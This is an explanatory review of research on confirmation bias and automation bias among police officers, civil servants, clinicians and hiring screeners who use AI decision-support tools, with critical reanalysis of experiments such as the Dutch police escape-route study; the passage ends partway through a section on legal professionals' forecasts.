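# Confirmation bias and automation bias among professionals who use AI decision-support tools

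## What the two biases mean when an expert uses a tool

Suppose robbers have raided a cash machine and driven off, and a police officer has one free patrol car to block either the road to the highway or the road into the neighbouring town. The officer thinks of the highway first, because people who rob cash machines nearly always get away in fast cars on fast roads. A computer system that predicts escape routes recommends blocking the road into town. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a choice much like this one, using a mock system modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing.

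Automation bias is relying on automated output instead of searching and checking for oneself, and so adopting its errors. An officer with this bias sends the car towards town because the screen shows that road. Confirmation bias is giving information that supports one's existing beliefs more weight than it deserves as evidence. It would lead the officer to reject the recommendation, though he would have welcomed it if it had named the highway. Research on the two biases developed separately. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) brought them together for the study of government in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, they noted that the two groups of researchers had not yet engaged with each other's work.

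### Why a person still decides

A decision-support tool is a system that gives a recommendation, score or prediction to a person who makes the final decision. Police forces use such tools to map where crime is likely, and courts use them to score the risk that a defendant poses. Hospitals use them to read scans, check prescriptions and warn of sepsis. Some tools apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning to find patterns in large numbers of past cases, and it may be hard to say why they gave a particular answer.

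Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that full automation is often best for tasks that need no flexibility and carry a low risk of failure. Police work is rarely like that. As Selten and colleagues argue, no mathematical model can capture every relevant feature of a local situation, and a system that learns from old records can reproduce the prejudices and mistakes of the people who made those records. Organisations therefore tend to leave the final decision to an official, whose job is to add relevant information the tool cannot capture and to catch its errors.

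Both jobs depend on the professional's prior judgement, which is what they think, or would think, before seeing the tool's advice. Advice is congruent if it agrees with that judgement and incongruent if it disagrees.

### Automation bias: commission and omission

The standard definition of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in “glass cockpits”, where screens have replaced most of the dials. They used the term for errors that people make when they use automated cues as a “heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing”. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the definition covers only shortcuts that replace checking. A pilot who checks a warning against the instruments and then obeys it shows no automation bias, even if the warning later proves false.

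Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contradictory information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and most of the pilots complied. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an autopilot lets the aircraft drift from its altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot fails to notice that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree. For a radiologist, the equivalent would be missing a tumour that the software left unmarked.

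Omission errors are hard to attribute to a tool because people also overlook things without one. Skitka addressed this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, by giving eighty students a simulated flying task and only some of them a monitoring aid. The aid failed to announce six events out of a hundred. Students with the aid missed more of those six than students without it, which suggests that automation contributed to the errors.

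Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that contrary evidence must have been within reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction when the instruments visibly contradict it may be showing automation bias. If nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction, the same act is an error but not automation bias. They also exclude cases in which someone had an unreasonable workload and no real chance to check.

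The mental process is less settled. People may never look at the contrary evidence, or they may look at it and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, and the second strong automation bias, which they regard as misplaced deference. Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios that made the computer's advice and the other readings equally prominent, so that a failure to look could not explain a wrong choice.

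The explanations divide along similar lines: people may be saving effort, or they may trust the machine more than its record warrants. Both explanations may be right in different settings. In Skitka's work with Mosier, as Jovchevski and colleagues report it, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the information was easy to see, but mattered much less when people had to find it. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against using "over-reliance" as a catch-all for such errors, because the label can hide their causes and lead to remedies, such as more training, that do not address some of those causes.

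### Confirmation bias: seeking and weighing

Confirmation bias is the older and much broader idea. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes or expects. He distinguishes it from the work of a barrister, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, because people with confirmation bias mostly build theirs without realizing it and may think they have been fair.

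Professionals usually receive a tool's advice without having to look for it, so how they weigh evidence matters more here than how they seek it. Seeking also matters when a doctor double-checks only the advice she dislikes. Nickerson's standard for weighing evidence properly is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the escape-route tool picks the right road nine times in ten, whichever road that is. It is then nine times as likely to recommend the highway if the robbers took the highway as if they took the town road, and a recommendation of the town road is equally strong evidence that they took the town road.

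Now suppose the officer starts at odds of four to one in favour of the highway, for reasons independent of the tool's. Congruent advice should raise the odds to thirty-six to one, and incongruent advice should reverse them to nine to four in favour of the town road. An officer who adjusts fully to congruent advice but hardly at all to incongruent advice has confirmation bias in the sense used here. Disagreeing with the tool is not enough to show this bias, because an officer with a much weaker tool, or much better grounds for the highway, would be right to keep favouring the highway.

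Nickerson thinks the officer does not have to want the highway to be right. He distinguishes a motivated form of the bias, in which people defend a belief they value, from an unmotivated one, in which they favour a hypothesis even though they have no personal stake in it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, contrasts the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion with the goal of reaching a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that would justify it to a neutral observer, and they draw it only if they find enough.

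When a tool's advice matches what an expert already believes, it could give the expert a justification for that belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc make this argument about selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's beliefs or stereotypes about the person concerned. They suggest that officials can use the advice of a seemingly neutral algorithm to justify acting on a prejudice.

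Kunda also records an objection from the 1970s that has never been fully resolved. Critics pointed out that people may reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe, even if they have no wish to reach them. Similarly, a professional who trusts a tool more when it agrees with her may simply find its answer more plausible given her existing beliefs.

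### Four combinations of judgement and advice

When a question has two possible answers, the expert's prior judgement and the tool's advice can each be right or wrong. The expert can end up wrong in three of the four combinations.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prior judgement is right | Congruent advice. The expert keeps the right answer. | Incongruent advice. If the expert gives up the right answer: reversal error. |
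| The prior judgement is wrong | Incongruent advice. If the expert keeps the wrong answer: missed correction. | Congruent advice. The expert keeps the wrong answer, perhaps more firmly: false confirmation. |

Automation bias predicts reversal errors. The officer had good reason to block the highway, but accepted the tool's recommendation of the town road without testing it. Omission errors belong in the same cell, though less obviously, because the expert never forms the correct judgement she would have reached without the tool. A radiologist, for example, may miss a tumour because the software marked nothing, although she would have spotted it unaided.

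Confirmation bias predicts the other two errors, missed corrections and false confirmations. It leads the expert to discount advice that would have corrected her mistake, and to trust wrong advice too much when it matches that mistake.

False confirmation is the murkiest of the three. Someone who simply copies the tool will also be wrong in that cell, and so will a perfectly fair-minded person, since neither her own judgement nor the advice points to the right answer. The final choice therefore reveals little about which bias was at work. One has to look at whether the expert's confidence rose by more than the advice was worth, or whether she stopped checking. (With three or more possible answers there is a further complication, because expert and tool can both be wrong and still disagree.)

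How much harm each kind of error does depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose an officer working alone would get 80 of 100 decisions right, a tool would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right in 72 cases, only the officer in 8, only the tool in 18, and neither in 2. An officer who always defers to the tool would make 10 mistakes, 8 of them reversal errors, while one who never defers would make 20, 18 of them missed corrections. If the tool got only 70 right, always deferring would lead to 30 mistakes, and never deferring would still lead to 20.

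It is optimistic to assume that the expert's mistakes and the tool's are unrelated. A tool trained on police records may well reproduce the habits of police officers, and then the officer and the tool would be wrong together more often. In those cases, no disagreement alerts anyone to the mistake.

### Neither opposites nor rivals

The same person can show both biases, although Selten and colleagues present them as competing theories, which is reasonable for setting up an experiment. Automation bias concerns where information comes from and what the user fails to do because of that source, while confirmation bias concerns whether the information fits what the user already believes. The same officer might dismiss the tool's advice on cash-machine robberies, which he knows well, and follow it without checking on a type of crime he has never dealt with.

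Both biases can affect a single decision. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives once a normally dependable system agrees with her diagnosis. She shows automation bias by accepting the tool's answer in place of further checking, and confirmation bias by doing so because it matches her own.

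Algorithm aversion is close to the opposite of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term for people who discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring tools, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) describe the wider pattern with two older terms, calling too much reliance on automation "misuse" and too little "disuse". Aversion and confirmation bias both lead experts to miss a tool's corrections, but an averse expert would probably also discount advice that agrees with their own judgement.

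Complacency is reduced attention to a system that has usually worked. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to handle and when they are at the end of a shift. Jovchevski and colleagues see little difference between complacency and weak automation bias. It is still useful to have separate terms for lax monitoring and the wrong decision it may lead to.

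Anchoring is the tendency to let early information influence the final judgement too much. The Behavioral Economics website's entry *Confirmation bias* lists it among the processes that can produce confirmation bias without any motive. An officer using a decision-support tool may anchor on his own idea if he studies the map first, or on the tool's recommendation if he sees that first.

The two biases weaken human oversight in different ways. Officials with automation bias let through even errors by the tool that they would have avoided on their own. Officials with confirmation bias still stop errors that conflict with their own view, but they let through errors they share and reject some of the corrections the tool was meant to provide.

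## The experiment with Dutch police officers

Selten and colleagues ran their experiment as an online survey in May and June 2021. Contacts in four police departments sent it to about 400 officers who were doing street work or had done it. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of the three fictional crime cases, and nearly all of them were qualified for street duty. The sample is unusual because most experiments on algorithmic advice recruit whoever is easiest to reach, and those people rarely have a trained judgement that the advice could confirm or contradict.

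The mock tool was called HOV, from the Dutch for "help with intercepting suspects". Selten's Utrecht master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms* (2021), reprints the instructions given to the officers. The officers read that in tests the HOV had usually predicted escape routes better than a human, so they should take its advice seriously. They also read that their own knowledge, experience and intuition still mattered and that they could ignore the advice.

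### One officer, two roads

In the cash-machine vignette (a short invented case), the officer is on patrol in the middle of the Netherlands at half past six in the evening. The officer hears over the radio that someone has blown open a cash machine and that a witness saw two suspects drive west in a grey sports car. Few other units are close. In an app, the HOV marks the highway entrance and the road into the neighbouring town as possible escape routes, and recommends covering one of them.

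For each crime, the experiment randomly varied whether the HOV recommended the congruent or the incongruent location and whether the advice came with an explanation. This 2 by 2 design gave each vignette four versions. The same officer could get congruent advice about the cash machine and incongruent advice about the next crime.

Selten and colleagues used several rounds of interviews with police officers (two rounds, according to the thesis) to predict what officers in general would think. They did not ask each participant for a judgement before showing the advice. Because the interviewees expected cash-machine robbers to take the highway, the highway entrance counted as the congruent location for every participant.

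The other two crimes worked the same way. In one, two burglars flee north on a scooter with a German number plate. The congruent location is on the fastest route to Germany, and the argument for the incongruent one is that burglars often use quiet roads. In the other, an attacker drives east in a red car after a stabbing at half past three in the morning. The congruent location is on a main road to the east, and the incongruent one is a central point where many routes meet.

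Each explanation gave a reason for considering each location, then the recommendation. In the robbery, an officer with explained but incongruent advice read that the HOV had considered the highway because such robbers often escape that way, and the other location because blocking it would keep the suspects out of the town. It therefore recommended the second location. The researchers kept the explanations simple and contrastive (comparing the recommended option with the alternative) because earlier work had found such explanations the most persuasive for people without technical training.

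### More trust in advice that agreed

After choosing a location, the officers rated how far they trusted that the HOV had used the right information, given a correct recommendation, assessed the situation objectively and weighed everything relevant. They then rated how reliable they found the advice overall. The study measured trust as the average of these five answers, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

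| Mean trust | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice | 5.26 (56 vignettes) | 5.25 (76 vignettes) |
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 (72 vignettes) | 4.98 (90 vignettes) |

Across all 294 vignettes, officers trusted incongruent advice 0.377 points less than congruent advice, or about a third of the standard deviation of the officers' ratings. Selten and colleagues accounted for officers answering up to three vignettes each and found that a gap this large would be very unlikely if congruence made no difference to trust (p = .003).

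Explanations made no significant difference (p = .328), and their effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, although this result was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

### The case for confirmation bias

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias when they use such a tool. Their argument has some force, because officers trusted the HOV more when it named the road their colleagues would have expected, even though every version came with the same claimed record and the recommendations were randomly assigned. *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment*, a news item from the ALGOPOL research project on algorithms in policing, states the finding most bluntly: officers trust the system only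 when it confirms what they already thought, even if its recommendations are explained.

Although the authors also see a worrying consequence, they find it hopeful that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge will not accept everything a tool recommends, and so can catch faulty advice. In his thesis, Selten goes further and treats a certain amount of confirmation bias as a safeguard, since it keeps professionals using their own judgement.

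But officers will not catch a faulty recommendation that matches their own prejudice. Removing bias from the tool may not help either, because its advice will then contradict biased officers in exactly the cases where their bias matters, and they will be inclined to distrust it. Selten and colleagues therefore argue that police forces cannot rely on individual officers alone to judge a tool's quality, and also need safeguards in the organisation.

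González, De Martini and colleagues report a failure of this second kind. They studied a predictive algorithm that corrected for some groups' crimes being recorded more often than others'. The algorithm did not improve predictions, because officers who overlooked this uneven recording also overrode the corrections. Those officers may have misread the data, though, which is different from favouring a belief because it is one's own.

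### How large the trust gap is

Officers trusted incongruent advice somewhat less than congruent advice, but they did not distrust it. Their mean ratings for it, 4.73 and 4.98, were above the neutral point and close to 5, which stood for mild agreement. The claim that officers trust a tool "only" when it agrees with them is therefore too strong.

In 67 further vignettes, the HOV showed the two escape routes but recommended neither. Selten and colleagues left these answers out of the article because they could not use them to test their preregistered hypotheses, but the thesis includes them. In the thesis's figures, mean trust in this group was 4.99. Compared with this group, trust was only about 0.1 lower when the advice was incongruent and nearly 0.3 higher when it was congruent.

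Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. An officer who believes the robbers took the highway can hardly agree that the HOV gave "a correct recommendation" when it named the other road. That answer may be reasonable, and it reflects disagreement about the robbers' route as much as distrust of the tool.

The groups also differed slightly in their trust in technology in general. Officers who got congruent advice without an explanation reported more of this trust than those who got incongruent advice without one (5.60 against 5.03). Trust in the advice differed most between these same two groups. The authors think the difference in general trust is too small to matter, and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it.

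Another weakness of the design probably hid some of the effect. In 18 of the 67 vignettes without a recommendation, the officer chose the location that the researchers had labelled incongruent. Roughly a quarter of the officers who received "incongruent" advice may therefore have agreed with it, and a similar share of those who received "congruent" advice may have disagreed. If officers trust advice more when it matches their own view, this mislabelling would hide about half of the true difference in trust between the two groups. Asking each officer for a judgement first would have avoided the problem, but it might have made them more attached to that judgement.

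### What the officers did

Trust matters here because of what it might do to decisions, and the article does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice. Its appendix does contain a simple regression that links the two:

log-odds of following the advice = −0.905 + 0.243 × trust

Mean trust was about 5.25 for congruent advice and about 4.87 for incongruent advice. The published coefficients give a 59% chance of following advice at the first level of trust and 57% at the second, though this calculation does not appear in the paper. The difference in trust alone would therefore change about two decisions in a hundred. Even a two-point rise in trust, from 4 to 6, would increase the chance of following advice only from 52% to 63%.

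The calculation covers only the effect that operates through trust, and officers had other reasons to follow the HOV's advice. Officers followed congruent advice in 114 of 132 vignettes (86%) and incongruent advice in 56 of 162 (35%), according to totals calculated from the figures for each crime in Selten's thesis.

Most of this apparently large preference for congruent advice has nothing to do with the tool. Without a recommendation, officers chose the congruent location 73% of the time, so officers who ignored the HOV would still appear to "follow" congruent advice in 73% of cases and incongruent advice in 27%. The influence of the advice is the change from that baseline.

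| Share choosing the congruent location | No recommendation | Congruent advice | Incongruent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% (12 of 24) | 69% (29 of 42) | 52% (27 of 52) |
| Cash-machine robbery | 78% (14 of 18) | 93% (43 of 46) | 68% (39 of 57) |
| Stabbing | 92% (23 of 25) | 95% (42 of 44) | 75% (40 of 53) |
| All three | 73% (49 of 67) | 86% (114 of 132) | 65% (106 of 162) |

Across the three crimes, congruent advice moved choices by 13 percentage points and incongruent advice by 8. Selten found only the first shift statistically significant and took this as evidence that confirmation bias was stronger than automation bias. This inference is weak, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't significant. Here the difference is 5 or 6 points, and its margin of error is more than 20 points in either direction, according to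 a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent.

The burglary is a bigger problem because the officers had no shared professional judgement for the advice to agree with. Those without a recommendation split evenly between the burglary's two locations, and those who got one did not rate the "congruent" advice as significantly closer to their own estimate than the incongruent advice. Yet the pattern comes from this crime. Without the burglary, congruent advice raised the share of officers choosing the congruent location from 86% to 94%, while incongruent advice lowered it from 86% to 72% and so moved more officers.

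That comparison slightly understates the case for confirmation bias, because congruent advice could raise the share of officers choosing the recommended location by at most 14 percentage points. Odds are a better measure when the starting share is so high. For the robbery and the stabbing together, congruent advice multiplied the odds of choosing the recommended location by about 2.8, and incongruent advice by about 2.4. These odds describe a group's choices rather than one officer's degree of belief, and the groups were small. Still, if officers had accepted advice that agreed with them and dismissed advice that didn't, the first figure should have been much larger than the second.

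The trust ratings provide stronger evidence. Officers trusted congruent advice more in all three crimes, by about 0.6 points for the stabbing and just under 0.3 for both the robbery and the burglary. The gap was widest for the stabbing, where officers agreed most about the right location, but it was no wider for the robbery than for the burglary, where they had no shared judgement. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that officers trust advice more when it matches their judgement, but very little evidence that such advice has more influence on what they do.

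Selten saw signs of automation bias in the stabbing case. Only 2 of the 25 officers (8%) who received no recommendation chose the central point, compared with 9 of the 28 (32%) who received an unexplained recommendation to go there. (The text of the thesis puts the increase at 84%, which does not match its own table.) These 9 officers followed a tool that was new to them instead of choosing the location that nearly all their colleagues preferred.

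The baseline is also flawed. The officers without a recommendation read that the HOV considered both escape routes equally likely, which is itself a kind of advice and may have drawn some of them away from the location they would otherwise have chosen. If so, incongruent advice had more influence than the table suggests, and congruent advice had less.

### Why the explanations seemed to do nothing

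The results do not quite support the claim by Selten and colleagues that what officers already know matters far more to how they use a recommendation than any explanation of it. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, and the upper end is as large as the effect of congruence. In the thesis, Selten calculates that the experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect on decisions only if explanations changed what at least 15% of officers did.

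Judging by the officers' choices, explanations made little difference. Officers followed incongruent advice in 36% of vignettes without an explanation and 33% with one, and they followed congruent advice in 86% and 87%, respectively.

The wording of the explanations may be part of the reason. Every explanation gave a reason for both locations, so an officer who favoured the highway saw the best argument for it directly above a recommendation to go elsewhere. The text did not explain why the argument for the town road was stronger. In the robbery and the stabbing, officers followed incongruent advice somewhat less often when it came with an explanation (23% against 34%), as one might expect if the explanation reminded them of their own reasons. Selten also noticed this tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

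More trust would not necessarily have been an improvement. In a later chapter, *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), two of whom co-wrote the article, argue that explanations in police work should keep officers from either stubbornly rejecting recommendations or complacently accepting them. An explanation that did this would raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, so average trust might not change.

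### No right answer, and no history with the tool

The researchers never decided which road the suspects took in any of the three crimes, so nobody can count reversal errors, missed corrections or false confirmations. For example, if an officer went to the highway against the HOV's advice, there is no way to tell whether that choice was right.

This weakens both implications the authors draw. The officers resisted unwelcome advice, but concluding that they would also resist faulty advice requires a further assumption. Preferring their own view would help officers with good intuitions catch many errors, but it would mostly lead those with poor intuitions to reject good advice. The worry about fair tools likewise depends on officers holding a biased belief about a suspect, but the vignettes described cars, a scooter and roads, and the only detail about the suspects' background was a German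 number plate.

Higher confidence after congruent advice could still have been a sign of false confirmation. Selten asked the officers how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that the suspects had taken the route the officers had chosen. The average was about 51 without a recommendation, 55 with congruent advice and 53 with incongruent advice, and he found no significant differences within any of the crimes. Agreement with the HOV did not make officers noticeably more certain, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

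Automation bias was unlikely to appear in this experiment, because the officers had only a short text and a map to check. They also made their decisions at a screen, with no real suspect who might escape. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that officers may decide differently on the street, where they often work in small teams and under time pressure.

The researchers also warn against reading too much into the weak signs of automation bias. They note that it occurs mainly in fields such as aviation, where people have long used highly reliable systems, and they call for research on how repeated use affects officers. Participants in the experiment encountered the HOV at most three times and never learned whether it had been right. If it had sent them to the right road nine times out of ten for a year, they might no longer consider the highway before following its advice.

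## Other evidence that agreement drives acceptance

The experiment with Dutch police officers relied on one mock tool and on the researchers' estimate of what an officer would think without advice. Other researchers have studied similar questions with citizens, civil servants, psychologists, lawyers and people screening job applicants. Few of their studies first establish what the participant actually thought. Most vary a related factor, such as whether the advice fits a stereotype or whether it comes from a machine or a person.

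### Choosing which teacher to let go

In three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to choose which of three teachers' contracts a Dutch school should end (an early version of the work was posted as *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, 2021). A numerical score predicted that one teacher would perform worst, but a written evaluation contradicted the score. Some participants read that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants who ended the low-scoring teacher's contract were counted as following the advice.

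The first experiment tested 605 ordinary citizens. When the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% followed it, compared with 11.9% when it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is about ±5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for the algorithm but is unlikely to have missed a large one.

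In the next experiment, with 904 citizens, the low-scoring teacher was sometimes Dutch and sometimes Moroccan-Dutch. Selective adherence would lead people to follow a low score more often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Participants followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch and 8.6% when the teacher was Dutch, an odds ratio of 1.50. The p-value of .042 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers commit to a direction beforehand, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08, above the usual .05 threshold.

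The result also looks different once the two sources of advice are separated.

| Share following the low score | Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Dutch teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from an algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | 1.0 points |
| Advice from a human expert | 12.9% | 6.2% | 6.7 points |

Most of the overall effect comes from participants who thought a person had produced the score, which leaves very little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm. With groups of roughly equal size, the one-point difference in the algorithm group has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the human-expert group. This does not show that algorithms are safer, because the interaction (the test of whether the effect of ethnicity depends on the source) was not significant.

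As in the police experiment, some participants counted as following the advice may have made the same choice without it. Someone who would have picked the Moroccan-Dutch teacher anyway is discriminating, but not because of the score. Measuring how common this is would require participants who saw only the written evaluations.

### Civil servants after a scandal

The third experiment is the most relevant to professionals because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert (odds ratio 0.54). If 12% of them had followed the expert, as the citizens in the first experiment did, about 7% would have followed the algorithm. The ethnic pattern also reversed, with civil servants following a low score less often when it concerned the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

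Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to the timing of their experiment. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

Both results fit this explanation. An official who had just read about the scandal might well distrust an algorithm's score, and might hesitate to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher because of any score. But the explanation came after the results, and there is no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The participants' occupation had also changed, and civil servants may know more about discrimination rules than the average citizen, or may take more care over how their answers look to a researcher. Repeating the experiment with officials after the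 scandal had faded, or in a country that never had one, would help separate these possibilities.

The results from the only professional sample in the series therefore do not support selective adherence. At most, they suggest that officials can suppress the tendency, or overcorrect for it, when they are thinking about discrimination.

### A different meaning of automation bias

These experiments define automation bias as following a machine more than a human, which is narrower than relying on automated output instead of checking for oneself. The measure would miss a participant who copied every score without checking, whether it came from a human or a machine. It would also count as biased a participant who reasoned well and followed the algorithm more because algorithms do predict better.

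The low rates of adherence do bear on the wider definition. Nearly nine in ten citizens rejected a score that a written evaluation contradicted. The contrary evidence was short and right in front of them, which made conditions favourable for catching an error. Those conditions were closer to the ones in the police vignettes than to the ones on a busy hospital ward.

The experiments also did not measure confirmation bias in the sense of professionals defending their own conclusions. They classed advice as congruent if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, but not every participant holds that stereotype, and no one was first asked which contract they would end. Few participants followed the score, so it probably conflicted with most participants' own judgment, whichever teacher it concerned.

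### When the professional already has a diagnosis

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied something closer to a professional's own judgement. They gave written cases to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew assessment and triage procedures well (triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind). A mock AI system supplied information about each patient's assessment and triage. The study used a between-subjects design, comparing people who saw different versions.

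Participants trusted and accepted the AI's recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses and professional intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that departed from their judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners show confirmation bias and do not simply defer to AI, and their implications for faulty and debiased tools are much the same as those drawn from the police study.

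As with the officers' choice of road, a difference in acceptance rates overstates the influence of agreement, because some participants would have chosen the recommended answer without the AI. The participants also rated their own expertise, so it is unclear from the study whether the sceptics knew more or only thought they did.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatments with an AI's recommendations in front of them. Seven of them ignored the AI, and the transcripts of their 21 decisions with it contained no sign that it had meaningfully influenced any. Advice that agreed with their assessment reassured them, but more often the advice disagreed and made them doubt. One clinician, who would normally have given fluid without a second thought, thought harder about starting vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The doubt did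 not change the group's decisions because the clinicians were already confident and fairly settled. Seven clinicians cannot show how common this is, but their responses show that advice can change how someone feels about a decision without changing the decision.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) measured both effects, though in self-diagnosis rather than professional work. Participants picked a diagnosis, received an AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted it, and then gave a final answer. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it confirmed their choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence shifted about one point more favourably after confirmation than after contradiction. The gap was similar (1.08 points) in the 76.5% of trials where participants kept their initial diagnosis.

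The two rates of change cannot be compared directly, because congruent advice recommends an answer the person has already given. The one-point gap in confidence also does not prove a bias unless we know how strong a sign the AI's agreement was that the diagnosis was correct. When the AI contradicted a diagnosis, people changed it nearly half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people listen only to advice they like. However, people diagnosing themselves may be less attached to their first guess than a psychologist would be.

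The closest comparable study of experts is *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages. They aligned more closely with AI advice when it mirrored their own flawed judgement.

### Correcting a biased hiring score

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested selective adherence when the tool was biased. They asked 260 German-speaking adults to help select applicants for two jobs, a manager of AI projects and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight male applicants with photos, short profiles and a score from 0 to 100% that a hiring algorithm had supposedly calculated. They could adjust each score with a slider. The algorithm then presented two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen in advance.

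The profiles came in matched pairs with equal qualifications. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. The other half saw applicants with Turkish names score 10% below their German counterparts, and no Turkish applicant reached the final selection. Most participants (78.5%) had no experience of human resource management.

Participants changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, by an average of 11.8 against 9.5 on the study's measure of the size of the changes. The difference was statistically significant (p = .005), but the bias accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much participants changed the scores. Participants were also more often dissatisfied with the biased selection of finalists than with the unbiased one (60% against 50%).

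On the whole, participants' changes reduced the penalty against Turkish applicants. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants facing the biased algorithm narrowed the gap between German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points more than the other participants did, which left a good part of the penalty in place. Participants also varied widely, and some lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further.

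When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 participants who had used the biased algorithm reported a bias in favour of German applicants, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased one. Participants who corrected the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, so some may have corrected individual scores without noticing the overall pattern.

The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the score changes in each of the two rounds. Only one of the six correlations was significant, the one between positive feelings towards Turkish people and changes in the manager round (r = −0.156, p = .012). They interpret this as showing that people with warmer feelings relied less on the algorithm. The negative sign fits that interpretation only if a higher number on the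 scale means less warmth.

This result is weak evidence. One significant correlation out of six is not very surprising even when no real relationship exists, and this one would not remain significant after the standard correction for six tests. It accounts for about 2.4% of the variation. The p-value is also consistent with a calculation on the full sample of 260, half of whom never saw a biased score. Finally, the measure adds up changes in both directions for all eight applicants, so someone who lowered every Turkish applicant's score would appear to "rely less" on the algorithm, just like someone who raised them.

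Attitudes had a slightly clearer link with noticing bias. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report that the algorithm favoured Germans (r = 0.183, p = .003). This analysis also includes participants who had no bias to notice, so part of the link could reflect how willing people were to call any algorithm biased against Turkish applicants.

An American experiment suggests less resistance to AI bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers had 528 participants screen applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate. The German result is partly consistent with this, since the German participants removed only part of the penalty. Both findings could occur without prior agreement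 with the bias if participants started from the number on the screen and adjusted too little.

### Lawyers and police officers weighing a forecast

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, recorded a numerical judgement from each professional before showing any advice. Their 1,019 American respondents included police officers, paralegals, lawyers and a few judges. In the first of three survey experiments, respondents read eight short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated each defendant's probability of another felony within two years. They then saw an estimate from a randomly assigned source (an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like themselves) and could revise their own. The estimate they saw was the same whatever the source.

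The researchers calculated how far each respondent moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − initial forecast| ÷ |advice − initial forecast|

A lawyer who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

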